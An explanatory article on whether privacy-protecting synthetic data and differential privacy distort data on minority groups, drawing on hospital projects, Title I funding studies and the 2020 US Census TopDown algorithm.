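# Does synthetic training data made to protect privacy distort what models learn about minority groups?

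## Private records, synthetic data and small groups

Synthetic data are artificial records or texts used in place of real ones. A model generates them after being fitted to real data or steered with it. Hospitals, statistical agencies and AI developers use synthetic data when the law or a promise of confidentiality stops them from sharing the originals. The idea comes from official statistics. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, trace it to the statistician Donald Rubin, who proposed in 1993 that agencies publish records drawn from a statistical model instead of real respondents' answers. Some releases are fully synthetic, while others replace only the sensitive columns. The model or procedure that produces the artificial records is usually called the generator.

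Most formal privacy methods limit how much any one record can affect the output. An ethnic, language or religious minority that makes up a small share of a dataset has few records, so these methods could plausibly distort its data the most, and a model trained on the synthetic records could then learn something false about the group. Testing this requires careful definitions, because studies measure different things as fairness.

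### Why organisations use artificial records

McGill University Health Centre and University Health Network, two Canadian hospital networks, plan to study lung cancer treatment together, but strict privacy rules make it hard for them to pool patient records. Digital Health Discovery Platform's *Building a synthetic data network in Canada* describes their plan to standardise the raw records, generate synthetic patients from them, and analyse the synthetic patients' treatments and outcomes. The project is a proof of concept and has no results yet. Turner and colleagues cite an earlier collaboration between Australian and Canadian hospitals for its speed. Setting up the analysis on synthetic records took one month, compared with a year and a half for a federated analysis, in which each hospital keeps its own records and shares only what it computes from them. The two analyses gave consistent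 answers.

A researcher may want to know from census data whether foreign-born tenants live in more crowded homes than other tenants of the same town and age. Published census tables rarely combine so many attributes, and the census forms are confidential. With a file of synthetic residents, the researcher can build the table herself. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that governments in the US, the UK and Israel have begun to release census data using such methods.

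Some agency files have a more modest purpose. The UK Statistics Authority's *Synthetic Data and Ethics* describes low-fidelity files that reproduce little more than the layout of the original, so that researchers can write their code or plan a study. In *What Are the Useful Characteristics of Synthetic Data?*, Oliver (2026) interviewed 19 researchers, who named governance among the barriers to getting real data, and planning and teaching among the uses of synthetic data. Misrepresenting a minority group in a practice file does little harm as long as nobody draws conclusions from the file.

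Synthetic data appeals to AI developers because their engineers can work with it freely. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey written mostly at Google, gives the example of a voice assistant. The developer can pay contractors to record commands, but contractors tend to speak more clearly and more alike than real customers, and they censor themselves. Customers' own commands would make better training data, but they are private, so engineers cannot read them to find errors, filter them or label them. The developer can instead fit a generator to the real commands once, under strong privacy protection, and let engineers read, filter and label the output. This may even help small groups, because a blurred version of real customers' commands could still represent unusual speakers better than recordings from a homogeneous set of contractors.

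### Why synthetic records can still expose people

The Canadian project's page calls its synthetic data "non-reversible". That description does not hold for synthetic data in general, and Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that such data are inherently private a common and dangerous misconception. A generator can memorise some of the records it was trained on and then produce copies or near-copies of them.

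Ganev and De Cristofaro describe the main attacks. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was among the originals. This alone can be damaging, because anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in a file of lung cancer patients also learns the diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a record and tries to fill in the rest. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover whole records. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (Pathak, Basak and Jana, 2026) presents a membership inference method that uses the distances between synthetic records and their nearest real records to estimate who was in the original data. The method beat an earlier one across four datasets and six generators.

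Many vendors use a simpler privacy check. They measure how close each synthetic record is to the nearest real one, do the same for real records that the generator never used, and pass the synthetic file if its records are not suspiciously close. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors rely on such tests alone. A common version compares the fifth percentile of the distances, so a file can pass even if one record in a hundred is a near-copy, which leaves the people behind those records unprotected.

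Regulators have not settled how private synthetic data must be. The UK's data protection authority says this depends on whether someone could infer the original personal information from the synthetic data. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* notes that guidance from the UK, Singapore and South Korea leaves the exact metrics and thresholds open.

### Differential privacy

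The main formal answer is differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by only a bounded amount. Let M be the whole random procedure that turns real records into a release, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

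Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, sets the bound, and a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy and more noise. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular patient is in a hospital's data. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, the release can raise that belief to at most about 52.5%. The ceiling is 73% with ε at 1 and 99.995% with ε at 10. Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below ten as reasonable and values below one as a strong guarantee. Near ten, the formula alone guarantees almost no privacy, so the case for such a value has to rest on tests with actual attacks and on the fact that real attackers know much less than the worst-case attacker in the formula.

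Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure, and it has to be very small. With 10,000 patients, a procedure that published each patient's full record with probability 1/10,000 would satisfy the formula at δ = 1/10,000, but would expose one patient on average. Practitioners therefore usually set δ below one divided by the number of people.

The protection comes from randomness. A generator that works from tables of counts adds noise to the counts. If the generator is a neural network, engineers usually cap each record's effect on each training step and add noise to the total. They also have to decide what to treat as one person's data. If a customer has had fifty conversations with an assistant, a guarantee that covers each conversation separately may not protect a bank account number that appears in all fifty.

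Privacy losses add up across releases that use the same patients' data, a property called composition. If a hospital releases one synthetic file with an epsilon of 1 and later a second file from the same patients with an epsilon of 2, the combined epsilon is at most 3. Tighter bounds exist for long series of releases. If the hospital instead splits its patients into separate groups and applies an epsilon of 1 to each, the total stays at 1, because each patient's data enter only one of the computations.

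Post-processing, which means changing the protected output without looking at the real data again, uses none of the privacy budget. Analysts can remove negative counts, draw a million more synthetic patients from the same generator or train ten classifiers on them, and the privacy guarantee still holds. Someone who suspects that the synthetic file misdescribes a minority can also correct it from outside knowledge without using the budget, but checking it against the real records uses up more of it.

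### Share, patterns and performance

The formula does not address accuracy. A hypothetical hospital illustrates what can go wrong for a small group. It has 10,000 patient records, 200 of them from speakers of a minority language. Of these 200 patients, 60 (30%) have diabetes, compared with 10% of the other 9,800.

The group's share of the data is right if about 2% of the synthetic patients speak the minority language. If only 1% did, the hospital would hire half the interpreters it needs.

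A generator could reproduce the number of minority-language speakers and the number of diabetics exactly and still get patterns within the group wrong. If it lost the link between language and diabetes, the synthetic file would show about 21 diabetics among the 200 speakers instead of 60, and checking only the totals would not reveal the error.

*Does a model trained on the data serve the group as well as one trained on real data?* This can't be inferred from the answers to the other two questions. If the model predicts diabetes from a blood test, and the synthetic file preserves the relation between test and disease for everybody, the lost link with language may hardly matter. If the model relies on language, age and address because no blood test is available, it may miss most of the minority's cases. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard use the term "synthetic trust" for unwarranted confidence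 in medical models whose synthetic training data fail to preserve such demographic patterns.

Which patterns survive in synthetic data depends on what the generator was built to represent, and its makers cannot foresee every use of the data. Turner and colleagues conclude that statistical offices cannot currently produce a synthetic public file fit for all purposes. They also point out that a file can closely resemble the original overall and still give a wrong result in a particular analysis. A general quality score for a synthetic dataset is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it represents any one small group.

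### Disparate impact

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, offer a definition that fits the question about trained models well. For each group it compares what users get from the synthetic data with what they would have got from the real data. Let R be the real training data, S the synthetic data made from them, and Tₖ a set of real test records from group k. Let f stand for what the user does with the data, such as training a classifier, and u for a score of the result, such as accuracy. The group's loss is then

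loss(k) = u(f(R), Tₖ) − u(f(S), Tₖ).

The generator has no disparate impact if, for every pair of groups k and j, |loss(k) − loss(j)| ≤ τ, where τ is a tolerance the user chooses for the application. Groups can be defined by more than one attribute, such as women of one ethnicity.

This test differs from checking whether a classifier is equally accurate for everyone. The invented figures below are for three generators, with accuracy in per cent and loss in percentage points.

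| Generator | Group | Trained on real data | Trained on synthetic data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Majority | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| A | Minority | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| B | Majority | 86 | 85 | 1 |
| B | Minority | 91 | 85 | 6 |
| C | Majority | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| C | Minority | 80 | 50 | 30 |

With generator A, the final classifier is ten points less accurate for the minority than for the majority, but the classifier trained on real data had the same gap, so the synthetic data added nothing to it. With generator B, the final classifier is equally accurate for both groups, and an auditor who saw only that classifier would pass it. But switching to synthetic data lowered accuracy by six points for the minority and only one for the majority. At a tolerance of three points, A has no disparate impact and B does. Generator C also has no disparate impact by this definition, although its data are nearly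 useless, so the definition makes sense only if the size of the losses is considered too.

The definition also differs from the goal of most earlier work on fair synthetic data, which was to remove bias already in the real data. Suppose the hospital referred 60% of majority patients with certain symptoms to a specialist, but only 40% of minority patients with the same symptoms. A de-biasing generator might produce 60% for both groups, while a faithful one would produce 60% and 40%. Andrey and colleagues take the real data as sound and treat fidelity to them as the goal. If the score is the distance between the synthetic and real referral rates, the de-biased file is exact for the majority and 20 points off for the minority. Their definition counts that difference as disparate impact, even though equal referral rates were what the de-biasing generator was meant to produce.

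Which is preferable depends on the use. Someone studying how the hospital treated its patients needs the 40%, while someone training a system to make future referrals may well not want it. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* *(2026)*, which proposes a de-biasing generator, acknowledges the risk that a model trained on corrected data may appear fair while it operates in a biased world.

The distance between a group's synthetic and real records does not measure the group's size. A generator could produce half as many minority records as it should and still score perfectly, so the group's share has to be checked separately. Also, only someone who holds the real records can compute the losses. If the hospital sets aside a tenth of its patients for testing, about 20 of them speak the minority language, so one patient changes the group's measured accuracy by five percentage points.

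### Approximation error and estimation error

A generator can misrepresent a group in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first, approximation error, arises when the generator cannot express the true pattern, however much data it has. For example, a generator that stores only the number of minority speakers and the number of diabetics cannot represent the link between them. A simple generator may also describe one group well and another badly if the second group's patterns are more complicated.

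Estimation error arises when the generator can express the pattern but has to learn it from few records or noisy statistics. In the invented hospital, the diabetes rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points among the 200 minority speakers and 0.3 points among everyone else, even without privacy noise. Andrey and colleagues found both kinds of error, sometimes compounding each other, in experiments on artificial data and US survey records. A larger epsilon reduces the part of the estimation error that comes from privacy noise, but it doesn't reduce the error from a link that the generator cannot store.

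## Why small groups are more exposed and more affected by noise

Privacy noise has to hide the presence of any one person, and one person is a much larger part of a small group than of a large one. The same noise therefore distorts statistics about small groups more. When a generator adds no noise, members of small groups are also easier to pick out than members of large ones.

### Noise on a single count

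A common way to publish a count under differential privacy is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number centred on zero. The size of the noise depends on epsilon and on the count's sensitivity, meaning the most that adding or removing one person can change it. For a simple count of people the sensitivity is 1, and the published figure is

published count = true count + η, where η has the probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|η|).

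The probability density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from the true count. If one more patient joins the data, the true count rises by one, so the probability of any particular published figure changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 when ε is 0.1. At that setting, the published count is off by more than 23 one time in ten. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the group, because it is set to hide one person in either case. An error of 14 is 28% of the count for a group of 50 people, but 0.03% for a group of 50,000.

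Relative sampling error also grows as groups get smaller, but more slowly than relative privacy noise. If one group is a hundred times smaller than another, its count has about ten times the relative sampling error and a hundred times the relative privacy noise.

### Rates within a group and tables with many cells

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example publishes the number of patients with and without diabetes in each language group. Each patient falls into exactly one of the four cells, so the hospital can use its full privacy budget for every cell. An analyst computes diabetes rates from the noisy counts. The table gives the approximate standard deviation of the error in each rate, in percentage points.

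| Group | True rate | Sampling error | Privacy noise at ε = 1 | Privacy noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minority-language speakers | 30% | 3.2 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 9,800 other patients | 10% | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

At an epsilon of 1, the noise adds little to the sampling error from having few patients. At 0.1, the noise is larger than the sampling error for the minority, but not for everyone else.

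More detailed breakdowns make the noise larger relative to the counts. If the hospital also breaks the figures down by sex and ten age bands, the 200 speakers are spread over 40 cells, with an average of five people in each, but the noise added to every cell still has a standard deviation of 14. Adding the cells back together doesn't recover an accurate total for the group, because the 40 errors combine to a standard deviation of about 89, which is 45% of the group.

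Tables that count the same patients have to share the privacy budget. If the hospital publishes ten, such as language by diabetes and language by postcode, splitting an epsilon of 0.1 equally leaves 0.01 for each table, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 141. Even with a total epsilon of 1, each table gets only 0.1. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes the same difficulty for the US Census Bureau, which cannot know in advance every question people will ask of its data. Each statistic gets a small part of the budget, and the published figures are least informative about small populations. These errors carry over to generators that use noisy tables, and adding noise when training a neural generator raises a similar problem.

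### Why rare records stand out

Members of small groups are easier to identify because their combinations of attributes are rare. Suppose the hospital's file records each patient's sex, age band (one of ten) and district (one of twenty), and patients are spread evenly over the 400 combinations. About 60% of the 200 minority speakers would then be the only minority speaker with their combination. Almost none of the other 9,800 patients would be unique, since about 24 of them would share each combination. Real patients are not spread evenly, so the actual figures would differ.

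A generator can reveal an unusual patient's record without copying it. The record can leave a trace in the synthetic file, such as a language or a very large bill that would not otherwise appear there. In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tested how visible these traces are. Their attacker attempts membership inference, which means she tries to work out whether a chosen person's record was in the original data. She knows which generator the data holder used and has 10,000 records from the same population. She fits the generator repeatedly, with and without the target's record, and trains a classifier to tell the resulting synthetic files apart. Then she applies the classifier to the published file.

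The researchers scored each attack by privacy gain, which is 1 if the synthetic file gives the attacker no advantage and 0 if it is as revealing as the real records. They used samples of 1,000 records from a US census income dataset and from Texas hospital discharges, and three generators without formal privacy protection. In each dataset they attacked five people chosen at random and five outliers with rare categories or extreme values. The people chosen at random had gains close to 1. In the Texas data, four of the five outliers had an average gain below 0.8 across the three generators under a simple attack. One had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, a neural generator for tables, which means the synthetic data gave that patient almost no protection.

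The risk was also hard to predict. Three Texas outliers had gains below 0.3 with CTGAN, but the same attack was less effective against a generator that samples every column separately. In the census data, an outlier had a gain below 0.32 even with that simple generator when the attacker looked at correlations between columns.

Differential privacy should prevent this, because at an epsilon of 0.1 it guarantees a gain of at least 0.89. Yet with the available software for two private generators, two of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.1. The programs read the possible categories and the range of each number from the real data, a step the guarantee did not cover. A category with only one patient could then appear in the synthetic file only if that patient was in the original, so the flaw is especially dangerous for someone who is the only member of a group in the data. After the researchers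 supplied the categories and ranges separately, the guarantee held for most outliers.

Supplying the ranges separately caused another problem in the Texas experiment, because they came from another year's records and did not match the data well. Average accommodation charges were around 10,000 dollars in the real samples but above 200,000 in files from one of the generators, even without privacy noise.

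Protecting outliers also made the data less useful for people who resemble them. Stadler and colleagues trained models to predict a patient's mortality risk category, with and without one outlier patient in the original data. Including the outlier raised the probability of a correct prediction for a similar patient by 19 percentage points when they trained on the real records, and by 2 points when they trained on output from a private generator with an epsilon of 1.

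The experiment measured how rare records were, not whether patients belonged to an ethnic or language minority. The Texas outliers were patients with very high charges or unusually severe illness, and the researchers tested only five per dataset. They cite earlier studies of other data releases in which members of minorities remained largely vulnerable. Their own results suggest that minority members are more exposed to the extent that their records are rarer.

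A private generator can hide each patient's record and still learn what the 200 patients have in common, if the pattern is strong enough to show through the noise. This is possible because the formula limits one person's effect to a factor of e^ε, but limits the combined effect of 200 people only to e^(200ε), which is about 485 million at an epsilon of 0.1.

### When noise with zero average causes systematic harm

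Laplace noise is as likely to make a count too high as too low. But organisations often apply a rule to the counts, and the errors in the results may not cancel out.

Suppose a health service pays for an interpreter wherever at least 10% of patients speak a minority language, and that it knows the total number of patients exactly. A clinic has 55 minority speakers among its 500 patients, and a hospital has 5,500 among its 50,000, so both qualify with 11%. At an epsilon of 0.1, the clinic has a 30% chance of losing its interpreter, because noise below −5 would put it under the threshold. The hospital would lose its interpreter only if the noise were below −500, which practically never happens. A clinic with 45 minority speakers among 500 patients has a 30% chance of gaining an interpreter by mistake, so the total number of interpreters may hardly change even though some patients lose theirs.

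Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, studied the rule that decides where US authorities must provide ballots and other voting help in a minority language. One of its tests is whether more than 5% of the relevant people have limited English. In their data, 4 of the 80 relevant people in Loving County, Texas, had limited English, as did 160 of 3,305 in Union County, New Mexico. Both shares are close to the threshold, but noise made Loving County's share vary far more.

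The rule also has a condition about schooling. Because a county must meet both conditions, noise is most likely to misclassify the counties that do. If noise makes the result for each condition wrong 20% of the time, independently, a county that meets both loses its ballots 36% of the time, while a county that meets neither gets them by mistake only 4% of the time.

Noise can also distort the division of money when there is no threshold. Title I, a US federal programme, gives school districts billions of dollars a year according to how many of their children come from poor families. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) simplifies the formula so that each district receives its count multiplied by a known amount per child. With that formula, if the noise averages zero, the errors in dollars do too. In any one year, some districts can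 still get too much money and others too little, which the paper treats as a trade-off for protecting the privacy of disadvantaged households.

Fioretto and colleagues instead modelled the division of a fixed sum, as *Fair Decision Making using Privacy-Protected Data* (2019) had done before them in an empirical study. If xᵢ is the number of poor children in district i and aᵢ is a weight for spending per pupil, then

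share of district i = aᵢxᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ.

The noisy counts now appear below the line too, and errors in a divisor do not cancel. For example, the average of 1/80 and 1/120 is about 0.0104, which is more than 1/100. Fioretto (2024), in *The Unintended Effects of Privacy in Decision and Learning*, gives a general approximation:

average error ≈ ½ × curvature of the formula × variance of the noise.

A linear formula has no curvature, so noise causes no average error. The Title I formula curves by different amounts for different districts, so their average errors differ.

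Removing negative counts adds another bias. Fioretto and colleagues show that if the data holder replaces every negative count with zero, the average published count becomes x + (b/2) × e^(−x/b), where x is the true count and b is the scale of the noise, here 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count averages 5 for a district with no poor children and about 8 for a district with 5, while a district with 50 is hardly affected. The 2020 census figures have the same kind of bias.

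In the paper's simulations of New York, small districts typically received too much money and large ones too little. Some districts received up to $42,000 less than they should have. The reported average misallocation was $43,281 for an epsilon of 0.001, $4,328 for 0.01 and $866 for 0.1. These amounts do not shrink in proportion to the bias estimates printed beside them, so I trust only their rough size. An epsilon of 1 already counts as strong protection, and the largest amount comes from an epsilon a thousand times smaller.

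On average, large districts lost money from these errors and small ones gained it. The problem for small districts is mostly uncertainty, because an agency publishes its counts only once, and at an epsilon of 0.1 a district with 50 poor children could easily appear to have 36 or 64.

### Privacy noise and the errors already in the data

The counts used to distribute Title I money are estimates, so they contain errors even before anyone adds privacy noise. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed and colleagues (2022) compared the two sources of error. They simulated 1,000 alternative sets of the official child poverty estimates for each district, using the Census Bureau's guidance on how uncertain those estimates are. They then repeated the simulation with privacy noise at an epsilon of 0.1.

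Data error alone cost districts an expected $1.058 billion of the money they were entitled to. Adding privacy noise raised the expected loss to $1.109 billion, about 5% more. Steed and colleagues found that the existing data error particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups. Removing the privacy noise would have left most of that harm in place. They also found that changes to the funding policy could reduce the unequal effects of both kinds of error.

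Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, objected that the simulation scattered possible true counts around the published estimates, although the estimates actually scatter around an unknown true count. They tried two corrections. One left the results almost unchanged, and the other put the loss from data error at $2.385 billion, with privacy noise adding only 1.8%. Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023), in *Response to comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, called the method a valuable improvement. The loss from data error is thus uncertain by a factor of about two, but it exceeds the loss from privacy noise in every version.

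The effect of noise in the smallest districts can still be invisible in a national total. When two independent errors combine, the larger one dominates. In one hypothetical district with 10,000 poor children and a data error of 1,000, privacy noise of 14 barely changes the combined error. In another with 50 poor children and a data error of 15, the same noise raises the combined error to about 21, an increase of more than a third. The 5% therefore need not apply to small districts.

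In *Child poverty by local school district and allocation of federal Title 1 funding*, Sojourner and Van Riper estimated the number of poor children in each district from the published census file and again from a version with differential privacy. The two estimates differed by 8.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 13.2%, so the difference was much larger in some districts than in others.

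Steed and colleagues also added noise only to the estimates that the funding formula uses. An agency that had to spread the same epsilon across many detailed tables would need far more noise on each figure. In Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022), co-author Alessandro Acquisti warned against over-generalising from the study and said that researchers need to examine the effects of differential privacy case by case.

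## How the 2020 US census turned noisy counts into records

For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau had to add noise to billions of counts, nearly all of them zero, under a single privacy budget, and then convert the noisy counts into a file with one artificial record for every resident. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, TopDown, which sets the national figures first and works down to individual census blocks. The resulting file is synthetic data in the sense used above, and *Census TopDown* (Cohen and colleagues, 2022) also describes it as synthetic.

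In the three previous censuses, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges similar households between places. It dropped swapping after its own staff used the 2010 tables to reconstruct individual records. According to *Equitable differential privacy*, they worked out the exact sex, age, race, ethnicity and census block of 46% of the population.

### Noisy counts at six levels

States use the redistricting file to draw electoral districts. It gives each person's block, type of housing (a household or one of seven kinds of shared quarters, such as prisons and student housing), whether they are old enough to vote, whether they are Hispanic, and their race. People can choose any combination of six race categories, which makes 63 possible answers. That allows 8 × 2 × 2 × 63 = 2,016 kinds of person in each block. With 5.9 million blocks where someone might live, the file has almost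 12 billion counts. The country has about 330 million residents, so at least 97% of the counts must be zero.

The simplest method would be to add noise to every block's counts and sum them for larger areas, but the errors would accumulate, as they did across the hospital's 40 cells. In an example from Abowd and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each block's population gives the national total an error with a standard deviation of about 2,400. If the Bureau instead splits the same privacy budget equally among six levels (nation, state, county, tract, block group and block) and takes a separate noisy count at each, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.4 at every level. This makes the counts for large areas far more accurate, though those for single blocks become less so.

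TopDown counts at all six levels but splits the budget unequally. The total epsilon for the redistricting file was 19.61, as the Census Bureau (2021) announced in June of that year, with 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing units. The noise comes from a bell-shaped distribution over whole numbers, which produces very large errors less often than Laplace noise does. The Bureau does its accounting for this kind of noise in another unit, ρ (rho), and converts the result to epsilon at a δ of one in ten billion. For persons, ρ was 2.56. Each level gets a share of ρ, and each table within a level gets a share of that:

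variance of the noise = 1 / (ρ × level's share × table's share).

The block level received 4% of the total privacy budget of 2.56, and the most detailed table received 96% of that share. The noise variance is therefore 1 / (2.56 × 0.040 × 0.963), or about 10, and the standard deviation is about 3.2. The table below applies the same formula to the other published settings.

| Level | Share of persons budget | Noise on total population (standard deviation) | Noise on each of the 2,016 detailed counts (standard deviation) |
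|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | none | 4.4 |
| State | 35.1% | none | 4.5 |
| County | 10.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Block | 4.0% | 89 | 3.2 |

The direct count of a block's population is almost useless with this much noise, so the algorithm has to estimate the population from all the other information available.

Most of the noise in the table is mild because the epsilon is large. At an epsilon of 1 and the same δ, every standard deviation would be roughly fifteen times as large. The census therefore shows how a lenient privacy setting affects small groups.

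### Exact figures and the fitting step

The Bureau added no noise to the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, or the number and type of occupied shared quarters in each block. The state totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, and the Bureau already treated the number and type of addresses as public information. It did add noise to the number of people in each block, which swapping had left unchanged.

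Some of the noisy counts are negative, and they contradict each other. The counts for a state's counties don't add up to the count for the state, for example. The Bureau could have published them anyway, but its existing software builds tables from individual records, and a file can't contain −3 people. TopDown therefore looks for numbers that could describe a real population. It starts with the nation and chooses the values x that minimise

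Σ (count implied by x − noisy count)² / variance of the noise,

subject to three conditions: no value may be negative, the exempted figures must be exact, and the parts of an area must add up to the numbers already settled for the whole area. A second step rounds the results to whole numbers without breaking these conditions. The algorithm then treats the national figures as final and fits the states to them, then the counties to each state, and so on down to the blocks. At the end, a count of three becomes three identical records.

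Apart from the exempted figures, all of this is post-processing, so it costs no privacy budget, but it does introduce bias.

### How removing negative counts moves people

Suppose a block has twenty groups, one with 30 members and nineteen with none, and, for simplicity, that the block's total of 30 is fixed. With noise of about the size in the table, the large group's count might be 30, and the empty groups' counts might be −5, −4, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. These errors cancel out. But if the Bureau replaced the negative counts with zero and left the rest unchanged, the nineteen empty groups would have 25 people between them, and the block would have 55.

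The fitting step must make the counts add up to 30 again. The closest non-negative numbers with that total come from subtracting the same amount, here 3.25, from every count and replacing anything below zero with zero. The large group falls to 26.75, and three of the empty groups keep 0.75, 0.75 and 1.75. After rounding, the large group has 26 or 27 people, and the other three or four records describe people who don't exist. Over many repetitions with fresh noise, the large group loses an average of nearly four people, or about an eighth of its members.

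The arithmetic is the same whichever group is larger. If all 30 residents of a block are Black, the file will typically show about 26 Black residents and four invented residents of other races. The file therefore tends to undercount members of a minority in blocks where they live together and to add them to blocks where none of them live.

The real algorithm fixes the block group's figures but not the block's total. For each of the 2,016 kinds of person, the blocks must add up to the number already set for their block group, so the people added to empty blocks are taken from populated ones. Abowd and colleagues measured this by running the algorithm with its final settings on the confidential 2010 census records. Blocks with no residents gained 2.7 people on average, and half of the blocks with at least 1,000 residents lost 26 people or more.

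Counts also tended to be too low in diverse areas and too high in uniform ones. The most diverse fifth of block groups came out 2.9 people too low on average, and the least diverse fifth 1.7 too high. This is probably because a diverse area has more occupied categories that the fitting step can take people from, and fewer empty ones it can add them to. The errors are small for areas that typically have over a thousand residents, but they don't average out across diverse areas as pure noise would.

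The Bureau reduced this bias by fitting in stages. Between the state and block-group levels, TopDown first fits each area's total population, which is rarely close to zero, and then distributes the people among the detailed categories. In the most diverse fifth of tracts, this cut the average shortfall from 0.26 people to 0.04. The bias in blocks did not change, because the algorithm fits everything at once there. Abowd and colleagues attribute the bias entirely to the requirement to produce records, since the noisy counts are unbiased.

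Records that are each possible can also be implausible together. TopDown processes persons and housing units separately, so nothing ensures that the people in a block form plausible households. Roll Call's *Redistricting to test new census method for protecting user data* (2021) reported thousands of improbable results in the published data, including a block in upstate New York that it compared to the Boxcar Children, the orphans in a series of children's books.

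### What users found in the early test files

Between 2019 and 2021 the Bureau repeatedly ran TopDown on the 2010 census and published the output so that users could compare it with the existing 2010 figures. The first file had an epsilon of 4 for persons, according to the Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), and the next three kept that value. In April 2021 epsilon rose to 10.3, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The final value was 17.14. The fitting step also changed, and in *New DAS Phase* the Bureau acknowledged that post-processing had distorted its earlier files.

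Two civil-rights organisations, MALDEF and Advancing Justice – AAJC, tested early files against the published 2010 data. Their preliminary report, *Impact of Differential Privacy & the 2020 Census on Latinos, Asian Americans* (2021), raised serious concerns about both communities. In the announcement, *Civil rights groups issue new report detailing potential harm* (2021), MALDEF's president Thomas Saenz cited "troubling indications" that the new method could lead to violations of voting rights. The report appeared on April 5, 2021, before the Bureau released the April file, so its findings apply to an epsilon of 4 and to a fitting step that the Bureau later revised. The published 2010 counts were also an imperfect benchmark, because swapping had already altered the counts by race and so accounts for some of the differences.

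In a larger study, *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the April file's populations for voting precincts in eight states with the published 2010 figures. Precincts with both white and non-white residents lost the most people, and precincts with a single racial group tended to gain. The average error was about 18 people per precinct, or 1%. Because the errors followed a pattern, they could add up over larger areas. The average congressional district changed by 308 people, but two districts in and around Philadelphia changed by an average of 2,151.

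The researchers also had a computer draw 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts from the April file, each with district populations equal to within 0.1%. When they measured the maps with the published 2010 counts, 9,915 missed that target. They suspected that the Bureau had caused some of the bias by tuning the system to be accurate for the largest racial group in each area.

boyd and Sarathy objected that the published 2010 data were not the truth either. In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022), Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues replied that swapping had exchanged only households with the same numbers of adults and children, so the published total for every block matched the confidential records. That makes the figures a sound benchmark for precinct totals, though not for the number of people of each race. The team conceded that some of the language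 in its first working paper had been too strong. Cohen and colleagues, who worked mainly with reconstructed data from Texas, had reached a more reassuring result: with suitably weighted regressions, analysts could still detect racially polarised voting.

### The Bureau's changes and the final settings

Alabama was suing over the new method at the time. In *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement* (2021), government lawyers told the court that the Bureau would consider the working paper along with other feedback. Six days later the Bureau announced the final settings. It said that users had found the counts for diverse areas biased compared with those for uniform areas, and that it had adjusted the fitting step in response. It also raised the budget, mostly for total population and for race by ethnicity at the block-group level and above.

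Kenny and colleagues repeated their analysis with these settings and added the results to the 2021 paper. Across the congressional districts they studied, errors ranged from −2,153 to 2,164 people with the April file and from −216 to 319 with the new settings. In the precincts, the bias against mixed areas remained, at about half its earlier size. The Bureau had corrected the areas in its own hierarchy, such as tracts, but precinct boundaries often cut across these. When the team simulated maps designed to create districts with a non-white majority, some precincts always ended up in such a district with one version of the data and never with the other.

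Abowd and colleagues judged the final data fit for redistricting. In the plans they examined, districts near the 50% line differed by only a few people and were as likely to move above it as below. This is compatible with the simulations, because small errors can change which map an algorithm draws even if they hardly affect the figures for an existing map.

### American Indian and Alaska Native areas

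Tribal lands fit the Bureau's hierarchy especially badly. The Navajo Nation, for example, covers parts of many counties in Arizona, New Mexico and Utah. Calculating a figure for such an area requires adding and subtracting many smaller units, each with its own noise. The Bureau therefore changed the hierarchy. In each state with tribal areas (36 in the 2010 test data and 37 in 2020), TopDown treats those areas together as if they were a separate state, with their own noisy counts. This makes a state's combined tribal population inexact, but the noise has a standard deviation of only about 1.

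Users of the April 2021 file reported that accuracy for tribal areas had fallen, and the Bureau adjusted the hierarchy again. Individual reservations still have no counts of their own, because the special branch combines all the reservations in a state.

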